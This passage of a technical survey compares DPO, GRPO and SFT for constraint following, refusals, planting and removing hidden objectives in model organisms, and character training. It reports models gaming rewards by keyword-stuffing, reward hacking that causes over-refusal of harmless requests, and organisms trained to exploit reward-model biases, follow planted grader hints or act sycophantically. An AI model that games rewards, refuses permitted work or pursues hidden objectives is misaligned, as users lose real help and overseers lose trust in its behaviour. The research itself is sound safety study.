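None of the functions checked whether a response answered the user's request. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained a final GRPO model with their full recipe, starting from the DPO-trained version of Tülu. Its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests fell by only 1 to 2 points, but its score for open-ended chat on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

One example shows how a model can satisfy the constraints and ignore the task. A prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. The model just repeated the required words in bold type. GPT-4.1 scored how well responses answered the requests with the constraints removed, and the model scored higher before the rule-based training than after it.

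The GRPO model had learned the constraint well but did not do what the user intended. Someone who asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice still wants a recipe, and the reward did not measure that more important part of the instruction.

*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. GRPO training on its 9,106 prompts, which have constraints that code can check, improved instruction following without reducing general performance. However, its general tests cover only knowledge, mathematics and programming. Pyatkin and colleagues' model also held up fairly well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a check for this kind of damage has to include open-ended answers.

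To restore quality, Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model that scores how well a response answers the prompt. If $V$ is the reward from the checking functions and $S$ is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. Suppose a prompt has one constraint, worth 1 point. A good answer that meets the constraint gets 2, a string of keywords that meets it gets 0.5, and a good answer that breaks it gets 0. The constraint still takes priority, but a string of keywords no longer scores as well as a good answer that meets it. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards likewise combine a rule with a helpfulness score.

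| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| GRPO, constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| GRPO, combined reward | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The combined reward recovered most of the lost quality, but the model kept less than half of its improvement on IFEval and about a quarter on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the reduction in instruction following as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 44.6 to 30.0. Other changes could explain some of that fall, since the combined run sampled 8 responses per prompt instead of 16 and stopped after 1,100 steps instead of the typical 2,000.

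They report no AlpacaEval scores for the matched DPO and GRPO runs, so the comparison can't show which method loses more quality for each constraint it learns. DPO may have been partly protected from this loss because its chosen responses came from capable chat models answering the request, and those responses would seldom have consisted of repeated keywords.

### DPO's loss with fresh responses and several verifiers

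In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed one of these confounds by training both DPO and GRPO on fresh responses from the policy. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on constraint data released by Pyatkin and colleagues. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a program checked every constraint separately.

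When a rule has several checks, it isn't always clear which of two responses is better. Suppose the malware rule has three checks: the refusal is under 20 words, it doesn't judge the user, and it contains no malware. A polite refusal of 30 words passes the last two, and a long lecture passes only the last. The polite refusal is better because it passes every check the lecture passes and one more, a relation called Pareto dominance. A ten-word refusal that judges the user also dominates the lecture, but neither refusal dominates the other, since each passes a check that the other fails.

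The study's DPO version, DPO-Pareto, applies the DPO loss to every pair in which one response dominates the other. One GRPO version, GRPO-All, rewards a response only if it passes every check, and another, GRPO-Rate, rewards the share of checks passed. The study's own method, POLPO, uses DPO's implicit rewards but treats all the comparisons in a group together. It raises the total probability of the rankings that agree with those comparisons, without forcing an order on pairs in which neither response dominates.

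The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which a response passed every check. The two programming columns are for other models, Qwen3-0.6B on MBPP and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on APPS.

| Training | Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints | *MulDimIF* constraints | MBPP programming | APPS programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.1 | 57.3 | 30.0 | 20.5 |
| GRPO-All | 56.4 | 88.3 | 41.5 | 23.6 |
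| GRPO-Rate | 57.1 | 89.1 | 42.5 | 23.3 |
| DPO-Pareto | 61.0 | 89.0 | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| POLPO | 61.3 | 90.1 | 44.7 | 25.9 |

On the first set of constraints, DPO-Pareto beat both versions of GRPO by about 4 points or more. Across three training runs, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for DPO-Pareto and at most 1.7 for GRPO, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On the *MulDimIF* constraints, the methods scored almost the same. DPO-Pareto scored below both versions of GRPO on every programming test, but the MBPP gap was hardly larger than the variation between runs, and the APPS results come from a single run of each method.

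These results suggest that the DPO loss wasn't the main reason for GRPO's large lead on IFEval in the earlier study. DPO trailed GRPO by 9 or 10 points on familiar kinds of constraint when its pairs came from other models, but did at least as well as GRPO when they came from the policy's own fresh responses. The two studies used different models and test prompts, so subtracting their scores would be misleading, but the pattern is consistent with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that online DPO and GRPO nearly tied. The new results provide little evidence about transfer, because Yamashita and colleagues drew their test prompts at random from the same collection as the training prompts.

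The training signal also differed somewhat between the methods, because GRPO needs a single number and DPO-Pareto uses comparisons. When the researchers used the Pareto comparisons in GRPO's update on MBPP, the result was 40.5%, slightly less than with either ordinary reward. So the comparisons alone didn't improve GRPO on MBPP, although they might have on the instruction data.

Partial credit made less difference than the problem of collapsed advantages would suggest. Before training on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints, 17.7% of groups gave a usable signal under GRPO-All and 47.7% under GRPO-Rate. After training, GRPO-Rate was only 0.7 points ahead, which is within the variation between runs.

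Rewarding the share of checks passed can also hide near-complete failure on one of them. In a small simulation, a policy assembled programs that had to print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, for every number from 1 to 60. Only 33 requires "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 sampled programs, the GRPO-Rate policy passed 98.07% of checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of being right about 33. Similarly, a policy rewarded for the share of refusal criteria it meets could score highly while failing the one that forbids supplying malware.

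### Refusals trained with learned rewards

Refusals are closer to the malware rule than word limits are, but the evidence on them is less direct. OpenAI tested rule-based rewards on refusals but did not compare them with DPO. Three studies from 2026 include DPO, but none includes an on-policy reward calculated from a written refusal rule.

The first is *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, in which Chen and colleagues trained models that reason in writing before they answer. They used a pass-or-fail safety reward in preliminary runs, but in the main experiments the reward came from ArmoRM, a learned reward model that scores safety, usefulness and honesty. They compared DPO with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. The first two columns show the share of responses to two sets of unsafe requests that the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged harmful, and the last shows refusals of *XSTest*'s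 harmless prompts.

| Training | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Refusals, *XSTest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 31.9% | 34.9% | 2.0% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% |
| SFT and GRPO | 23.2% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| ThinkSafe (SFT) | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% |

GRPO made the model somewhat safer than DPO did, and it caused no more refusals of harmless prompts. Both left the model far less safe than ThinkSafe did, which uses SFT on safe responses the model has written itself. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers built the DPO pairs, so the difference between DPO and GRPO could come from the data, the signal or the loss. The tests don't measure whether a refusal is brief or non-judgemental.

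GRPO's effects varied widely between models. On Qwen3-4B, it raised the share of harmful responses on another test, StrongREJECT, from 8.3% to 32.0%. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it reduced harmful responses on all three safety tests, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. The DPO comparison covers only Qwen3-8B, and the ranking could easily differ on a model where GRPO did worse.

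The researchers' version of GRPO also included an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over more varied responses. This is usually meant to encourage exploration. When every response in a group is unsafe, however, the advantages vanish and only the bonus and the KL penalty affect the update. Chen and colleagues show that the optimum over a set of equally unsafe responses is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_{H}}$$

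where $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the strengths of the penalty and the bonus. They set both to 1, so α is 0.5. If the only two reachable responses were two pieces of malware with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the optimum would change these to 0.75 and 0.25. The policy would become more varied but no safer. In training, the unsafe responses to difficult prompts did become more diverse while remaining common. GRPO without the bonus might have compared better with DPO.

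### When the learned reward is a poor guide

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, found the opposite ranking. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on a dataset of compliant answers and refusals. DPO learned from the dataset's own labels, while GRPO used a reward model trained on general comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, so GRPO's reward wasn't specific to the dataset.

The researchers combined tests of safety and general ability into an overall score out of 100. Among models with 7 billion parameters, the one trained with DPO scored 42.7 and the one trained with GRPO scored 38.2. With 1.5 billion parameters, the scores were 30.3 and 16.8. The smaller GRPO model refused even to explain how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits faults in the learned reward.

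An overall score does not show that the better method varied between some tests. In the larger model, one set of attacks succeeded 62% of the time after GRPO and 37% after DPO, but another succeeded 67% of the time after GRPO and 79% after DPO.

The study's new method, f-GRPO, also trains on the policy's own responses and uses the same learned reward. Its loss estimates how far the distribution of above-average responses lies from that of below-average ones. The researchers tried six measures of this distance. Four of the six versions beat DPO in the larger model and three did in the smaller one, so on-policy training with this reward didn't always do worse than DPO.

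A closer comparison for each version of f-GRPO is an offline loss based on the same measure of distance and applied to the labelled dataset. The offline loss did better in all 12 comparisons, by 7 to 25 points. Fresh responses evidently didn't make up for the weaker signal. A hybrid that weighted both losses equally did about as well as the offline loss alone, averaging 59.9 against 58.3 in the larger model and 47.2 against 48.4 in the smaller.

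These results reflect an unsuitable reward more than a weakness of rule-based training. A judge that checked whether each refusal was appropriate would have penalised the answer about recycling. But a developer who has good labels for the intended behaviour and only a general-purpose reward model may train that behaviour more faithfully with the labels.

### Near-perfect DPO metrics without a refusal

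Manacá is a Brazilian Portuguese language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe three failed attempts to teach it refusals with DPO. Two used preference pairs from existing datasets. The most informative attempt, on the first generation of the model, used pairs the model generated itself, with a good refusal as the chosen response and its actual compliance with a harmful request as the rejected one. This attempt used no separate reward, and the study includes no GRPO run.

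By the end of that attempt, the implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in nearly every training pair. Yet the model refused none of 16 harmful requests held out of training.

The other training figures help explain this. The average implicit reward of the chosen refusals rose to 0.85. With β = 0.1, their log-probability rose by 8.5, making them about 4,900 times more likely than before. If a refusal had started with a probability of one in ten million, it would still appear only about once in 2,000 responses. The stored harmful responses became about six times less likely, but the model could still comply using many other wordings. The chosen responses gained probability, so displacement wasn't the cause.

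Menezes and colleagues call the final scaled margin of about 1.0 perfect, but a DPO margin has no maximum. At that margin, each pair still has a weight of 0.26, about half its initial value, so the loss could still have fallen considerably. Longer training might have produced refusals. Like the model that ranked routes correctly but never wrote a valid one, this model did well on training metrics but not in its own writing. The researchers stress the choice of the first token. If the model nearly always begins by complying, it seldom reaches a point from which it could continue a learned refusal.

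The researchers succeeded with SFT on refusals mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests and general material, but the proportions mattered. An early mixture with 10.6% general material produced a model that refused all 16 harmful test requests but also half of 34 harmless ones. The final mixture, with 48.3% general material and more examples of helpful answers, produced a second-generation model that refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

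Before this training, the second-generation model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. GRPO would probably have worked poorly too, because most groups of eight responses would have contained no refusal to reward.

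## Planting and removing hidden objectives

Researchers use model organisms to check whether a method correctly identifies what a model has learned, and to test which kind of training removes an unwanted behaviour. A *hidden objective* is one that the model pursues without any instruction in the prompt and without mentioning it.

A model organism stands in for a model that picked up a fault by accident, so the way researchers train it affects what they can learn from it. If the training leaves unusually clear traces inside the model, auditing methods will look better than they are. If the training makes the behaviour unusually rigid, methods for removing that behaviour may look worse than they are.

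### An objective that extends beyond its examples

In 2025, Anthropic used SFT and reinforcement learning to make a Claude Haiku model exploit supposed faults in reward models, and had four teams investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced this model using Llama 3.3 70B. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, which needs complex infrastructure that open-source software supports poorly.

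The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and penalise health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. The researchers intended the model to learn the general objective of applying whichever biases fit the conversation. To test whether it had learned this or just a list of habits, they kept five biases out of the next stage. The model had read about these five but wasn't supposed to see any responses that used them.

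For the preference pairs, the model wrote six responses to each prompt. For four of them, it was given an instruction to maximise a reward model's score and an opening passage in which it began to plan how; for the other two, it was given neither. A judge listed the biases each response could have applied and the ones it did apply, and the reward was the number of biases on both lists. The two highest-scoring responses became the chosen ones and the two lowest-scoring the rejected ones. The signal therefore resembled a rule-based reward. The starting model wrote all the responses, but it wrote them before training, and some of them under an instruction that was later removed.

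DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. SFT on the high-scoring responses alone made it exploit the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often than before this stage. Both methods used the same high-scoring responses, so the difference comes from the loss and the low-scoring responses that only DPO used.

SFT's failure may still be an artefact of the filtering, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out. They tried to remove every example in which a held-out bias was applicable or applied, but the judge may have been worse at detecting when a bias was applicable than when it was applied. The remaining data could then contain accidental counterexamples. Suppose chocolate was one of the held-out biases and an ordinary soup recipe slipped through the filter. SFT would train the model to write recipes without chocolate. In a DPO pair, both recipes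 would lack chocolate, so the omission would hardly affect the margin. If this explanation is right, a better filter might have prevented SFT's failure.

The results were less encouraging on a harder test. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They measured how much more often the model followed the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model rather than to, for example, a mathematician. During training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points for the original Haiku organism but only slightly for the DPO-trained Llama, whose confidence intervals largely overlapped.

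That gap may not be due to reinforcement learning, because the two organisms also started from different models and the original had a round of SFT. The replication shows that DPO can teach an objective that extends beyond its examples, but it has no reinforcement learning arm, so it cannot show whether on-policy training would do so better. A matched arm would start from the same Llama model, already trained on the documents, reward the same count of biases, and have the model write new responses throughout training. The replication also measured each bias only on prompts where it clearly applied, so leakage into other prompts is unknown.

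### Equal behaviour with different internal traces

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether two model organisms that behave alike are equally easy to interpret from their internals. They trained 61 small models, based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, to show one of three behaviours: giving false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods. One added suitable preference pairs to the DPO stage of OLMo's original training, making up less than 2.5% of its data. The other six trained a finished model with DPO, SFT on example conversations, or SFT on documents describing the behaviour, each with or without unrelated data.

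A model that shows its behaviour more often is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until models within each family showed their behaviour at similar rates. Cake models gave the false facts in about 30% of responses, Italian food models showed their preference in about 12%, and submarine models mentioned submarines in about 75%. The 0.14% average leakage came from a fairly easy test, because the control prompts were general requests from which the researchers had removed the trigger topics.

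They then examined the models' *activations*, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. One technique, the *logit lens*, converts activations into probabilities for tokens. The table shows the results of applying it to the difference between each OLMo submarine model's activations and those of the model it came from, on general conversations. The last column gives the total probability, in the final layer, of tokens related to the behaviour.

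| Training | Expression rate | Probability of related tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO within the original training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO afterwards, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO afterwards | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| SFT afterwards, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| SFT afterwards | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The first and last models behave almost alike, but the trace in the last is 20 times as strong. This order changed with the behaviour, the base model and the technique, although models in the first row's category were usually among the hardest to read. The SFT conversations consisted of the prompts and chosen responses from the later DPO runs, so the difference between those rows comes from the loss, the rejected responses and the adjustments that matched the expression rates.

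The source of the training responses also affected how often the behaviour was detected. The directly trained organisms learned from altered responses written by another language model, and a tool that describes activations in words identified their behaviour 41.1% of the time. When the researchers instead trained a fresh model on responses written by an existing organism, the figure fell to 16.3%, or 5.6% if that organism had itself learned through DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that rewritten text has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace, whereas an organism expresses its behaviour in its ordinary style. On-policy training also uses text in the model's ordinary style, so it might leave faint traces too, but none of the seven methods was on-policy.

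A developer therefore can't conclude from matched expression rates and low leakage that two methods taught the same thing. The study also can't show which method makes a model express a behaviour more strongly, because the researchers deliberately removed that difference by matching the rates.

### Five ways to remove a planted objective

A 2026 technical report, which its researchers describe as ongoing work, studies how to remove hidden objectives. The researchers first used SFT to teach three models to choose a planted answer to multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt contained code that appeared to reveal the answer a grader would accept. In the second, the prompt's metadata contained the answer, and in the third, a fictitious authority endorsed it. After training, the models chose the planted answer in 98.5% to 100% of cases.

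The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with SFT, DPO, GRPO, PPO and a self-distillation method. They define *suppression* as the fall in the share of planted answers, in percentage points. Each range covers the three behaviours, with any repeated runs averaged first.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63–74 | 88–94 | 88–90 | 83 |
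| GRPO | 0 | 0–57 | 0–0.5 | 13, with PPO |
| PPO | 0 | 0–75 | 0–1.5 | 13, with GRPO |
| DPO | 0–4 | 0–3 | 1–68 | 9 |

The self-distillation method averaged 16 points. The overall means for DPO and reinforcement learning are misleading. Most of DPO's mean comes from one success on the 20-billion-parameter model, and without it the mean is about 1 point. Individual reinforcement learning runs ranged from 0 to 98 points. On Llama, GRPO reduced the code exploit by 82 and 77 points with two random seeds but not at all with a third. Reinforcement learning's 4-point lead over DPO is therefore no reason to prefer it.

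SFT seems to have erased the behaviour. In a control experiment, models that had never learned it matched the planted answer in 33% to 44% of cases, partly by chance. The organisms matched it in 26% to 34% of cases after SFT. After DPO, the organisms still matched it in 96% to 100% of cases.

### Saturated margins and silent groups

The researchers attribute DPO's failure to *margin saturation*. A pair's weight in the DPO loss shrinks as its margin grows, and the margin can grow while the planted answer remains almost certain. Suppose a model gives the correct answer one time in a billion and the planted answer nearly all the rest of the time. Raising the correct answer's probability to one in 100,000 adds 9.2 to the margin. With β = 1, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.0001, so training on that pair has almost stopped, yet the model still gives the planted answer about 99,999 times in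 100,000.

However, saturation can't easily explain all the failures. The researchers tried 36 combinations of settings, with β values from 0.01 to 1 and up to ten passes through the data. Suppression was zero in 35 of them and 0.6 points in the other. With β = 0.01, a margin of 9.2 lowers the weight only from 0.5 to 0.48. Lowering it to 0.0001 would take a margin of more than 900. Making the correct answer more likely could add only about 21 of that, because its probability can't exceed 1. The rest would have to come from the planted answer becoming less likely, or from other differences in wording between the two responses. A learning rate that was too low, or an error in the code, would also produce zero suppression in many runs.

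Whatever the cause, the loss fell despite the problem, as it did in the earlier attempt to teach Manacá refusals. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO settings for agents that use software tools. The best guide to which version to keep was whether the chosen responses had become more likely than under the reference model. Margin and ranking accuracy were less useful. Even the best guide isn't sufficient, because Manacá would have passed that test.

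GRPO failed because every response in a group gave the planted answer, which left no differences in reward to learn from. The researchers sampled eight answers to each of 30 questions, and Qwen never gave a different answer, even at a temperature of 2.0, which makes sampling much more random than usual. The Llama organisms also gave only the planted answer at ordinary temperatures, yet some Llama runs succeeded. The 2,000 training questions could still have produced rare exceptions that this sample missed, so chance may have determined whether a run began to learn.

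The researchers also report that on the metadata exploit, GRPO achieved complete suppression with eight samples at a temperature of 1.5 but none with 16. They suggest that extra samples dilute the gradient. But more samples can only increase the chance that a group contains a correct answer, and results varied so much between seeds that the 16-sample run may have failed by chance.

### Why the removal ranking may not generalise

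The design gave SFT a large advantage. SFT on a set of questions had planted the behaviour, and the removal data drew questions from the same set, with the same false hints but corrected answers, so SFT only had to replace one answer with another in a familiar setting. The researchers acknowledge that a developer who discovers a fault in a real model rarely has its exact trigger and thousands of corrected examples. The behaviour was also easy to overwrite. After DPO had failed, SFT on ordinary questions that didn't target the exploit reduced planted answers from 89% to 36% on average.

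The other methods also worked less well because the model misbehaved almost every time. A model that misbehaves 60% of the time would be much less prone to silent groups or saturated margins.

The results for the largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, are especially hard to interpret. Before any planting, it already followed the false grading code in 91.5% of cases, the metadata in 88.5% and the fictitious authority in 98%. Planting added at most 11 points, so the researchers were mostly trying to remove the original model's tendency to rely on information in its prompt.

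Another problem is that the DPO loss on this model reportedly fell from 1.59 to −7.70. The standard loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be negative, and it starts at about 0.69 when the policy and the reference model are identical. The researchers must have used a different loss or recorded a different quantity. Until they explain which, DPO's one success and its failures on this model are weak evidence about standard DPO. The smaller models ran on separate software, so this doubt doesn't necessarily apply to them.

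### Organisms that sometimes behave well

He, Jiang and colleagues trained a less rigid organism in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*. It also followed false hints in multiple-choice questions, but a fifth of its training examples had no hint. Their exploit rate is the share of questions on which the hint changes the model's answer to the planted one, counting only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The table shows accuracy on questions without hints.

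| Training | Exploit rate, GPT-OSS-20B | Accuracy, GPT-OSS-20B | Exploit rate, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| After planting | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| SFT | 6.0% | 58.0% | 3.6% | 46.9% |
| GRPO | 6.3% | 55.5% | 79.1% | 23.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.0% | 56.5% | 1.2% | 40.3% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 58.5% | 1.4% | 49.4% |

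On the 20-billion-parameter model, GRPO removed the behaviour as well as SFT did, whereas in the technical report it had achieved almost nothing on the same base model. The experiments differ in more than the starting rate, but the contrast suggests that the earlier failure depended on the model organism at least as much as on the algorithm.

GRPO failed again on Qwen unless a short round of SFT came first. He et al. attribute the failure to silent groups. But silent groups would have left the model roughly unchanged, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell by half. The Qwen organism also answered 9.7% of hinted questions correctly, not far below the larger model's 14%. Unstable training probably contributed to the failure.

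Their own method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO in which the current policy continues from fragments of bad responses as well as from the bare prompt. The researchers make these fragments by storing bad responses from the organism and cutting them off at random points. PEARL scores continuations of the same fragment against each other, which trains the policy to recover from mistakes already begun. It gave the lowest exploit rate on the larger model and, on Qwen, worked without the extra round of SFT. The study did not test DPO.

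### DPO and GRPO on the same planted sycophancy

*The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, one researcher's account of a small experiment, compares the two methods. The researcher used SFT to make Qwen3-8B sycophantic, then tried to reverse this with 3,074 pairs of honest and sycophantic responses. DPO trained directly on the pairs. GRPO trained on new responses the model generated, scored by a reward model that had been trained on the same pairs. The methods therefore differed in both the source of the responses and the loss, and neither used a written rule.

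| Measure | Before planting | After planting | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sycophancy | 0.256 | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.169 |
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 0.259 | 0.600 | 0.264 | 0.082 |
| Sycophancy about poems | 0.297 | 0.443 | 0.238 | 0.325 |
| Accuracy without pressure | 0.616 | 0.485 | 0.577 | 0.531 |

GRPO reduced overall sycophancy more than DPO did, mostly by making the model stand by its answers. It did worse than DPO on poems, which the reward model's training pairs didn't cover, and left the model less accurate and more inclined to hedge. DPO was more faithful if the aim was to undo the planting, since it came closer to the original model on both overall sycophancy and accuracy, but GRPO was more faithful if the aim was to minimise sycophancy.

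SimPO reached a low score of 0.176 with offline training, so fresh responses weren't essential. The GRPO figure came from the third of four attempts, after the researcher had changed the learning rate twice. The fourth attempt replaced the reward model's score with a pass or fail. Midway through training, half the groups had no variation in reward, and sycophancy ended at 0.312, worse than with DPO. This is consistent with the case for graded rewards, although the cut-off was the median of a learned score rather than a considered rule.

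DPO succeeded here, whereas many of its results in the technical report were zero. This is further evidence that it matters how often the model shows the target behaviour before training. The planted model was sycophantic in roughly half of its responses, so honest responses were already likely.

The researcher also trained simple classifiers to detect sycophancy from the models' activations. A classifier trained on the planted model still worked fairly well on the DPO model, scoring 0.784, but less well on the GRPO model, scoring 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reading is that DPO hid the behaviour while GRPO changed more of its underlying mechanism. But the GRPO model was also sycophantic less often and, unlike Szablewski and colleagues, the researcher didn't match the rates, so the lower score may partly reflect that difference. The classifiers could also have missed traces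 that aren't linear.

### Restoring a balance of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provide an independent test in which the planted behaviour varies in strength. They used SFT to train eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, with a different mixture of the two parties' answers for each version. Among answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99%. They then trained each version further on a new mixture, looking for the one that brought it back to an even split.

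A second round of SFT restored the balance in every version when the new mixture was close to balanced, with 40% to 60% Democratic answers. Under DPO, balanced data barely changed the versions, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. GRPO after SFT did about as well as DPO, except in the most extreme case, where no mixture restored the balance. Sequences that used both DPO and GRPO after SFT were the least effective.

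The DPO result follows from its loss. SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its data, so balanced data leads towards an even split. DPO measures change from the reference model, so when half the labels favour each answer, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, which means no change. If the reference model gives the Republican answer 95% of the time, an even split requires a margin of 2.9 towards the Democratic answer. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at that margin when about 57% of the labels favour the Democratic answer. If the reference model gives the Republican answer 99.9% of the time, an even split requires 67% of the labels to favour the Democratic answer.

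DPO's tendency to preserve the starting point can be an advantage. Liu and colleagues describe SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO as the most predictable ways to control a preference. But both turned a majority opinion in the training data into a larger majority in the model's answers. Training sequences that ended with GRPO exaggerated the majority least.

### Whether the removal lasts

A behaviour can disappear from a model's responses and return after further training. To test this on GPT-OSS-20B, He and colleagues trained the corrected models on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning. The exploit rate rose from 6.0% to 11.5% in the model corrected by SFT, from 6.3% to 12.7% with GRPO, and from 1.7% to 3.8% with PEARL. On-policy training alone made the removal no more durable than SFT did.

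In a second model organism, which had a less specific fault, SFT followed by GRPO removed the fault more durably than SFT alone. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to unrelated, open-ended questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. SFT on safe answers reduced this to 3.6%, and a short round of SFT followed by GRPO reduced it to 0.75%. After both models were trained on 6,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 17.4% in the SFT model but stayed below 1% in the GRPO model. Even after 18,000 examples, it reached only 3.2% in the GRPO model.

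## Training a character from a written constitution

A developer may want something much broader than a rule about refusals, such as a model that is candid and gentle in every conversation. A short checklist can't cover that, so developers describe the character in a *constitution* and use *character training* to make the model behave that way even when the constitution isn't in its prompt.

### From ten sentences to a trained model

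AI companies use character training but publish few details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version. They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including humorous, sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". They trained these characters into three small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

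The first stage uses DPO, with a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, as the teacher. The teacher answers each training prompt in character, with the constitution in its system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), and its answers become the chosen responses. The untrained student answers the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers become the rejected responses. Some prompts come from a general collection, and others target particular statements in the constitution. The researchers set β to 0.1 and added a KL penalty and a small SFT term that keeps the chosen responses likely.

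The second stage is SFT on 12,000 texts that the model writes about itself after the DPO stage: 10,000 answers to ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. In one biography, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, describes this data as on-policy, though strictly it is on-policy only at the first training step. Lambert, who worked on the project, also reports that it is easy to imprint a character but hard to create data that matches the developer's intentions.

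### Tests against prompting and steering

Maiya and colleagues compared their models with two methods that need less compute. One puts the constitution in the system prompt. The other, *activation steering*, shifts the model's internal activations in a fixed direction as it generates text.

The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise which of the 11 characters had written a response. Then they told each model to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the trained models stayed in character best on average.

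In a harder test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual style, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The researchers measured how well a classifier recognised each character using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a character's responses that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are right. After DPO alone, the average F1 was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After both stages, it was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

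A judge also compared pairs of responses for coherence. The table shows how often it preferred the fully trained model.

| Compared with | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO stage alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the model that had written the chosen responses, so it may have favoured student models whose responses resembled its own. The researchers acknowledge that model-based grading can be circular and recommend using human raters.

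Another test offered the model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models also chose traits opposed to the intended ones less often, although the constitutions describe only the intended traits. *Side Effects of Character Training*, which uses a separate benchmark of values, likewise finds that most character-trained models take on the intended traits.

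Maiya and colleagues reported notable losses of general ability only in the malicious models, whose constitution prescribes subtly wrong answers. But in their own results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to about 48% under both of the benevolent characters they tested, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

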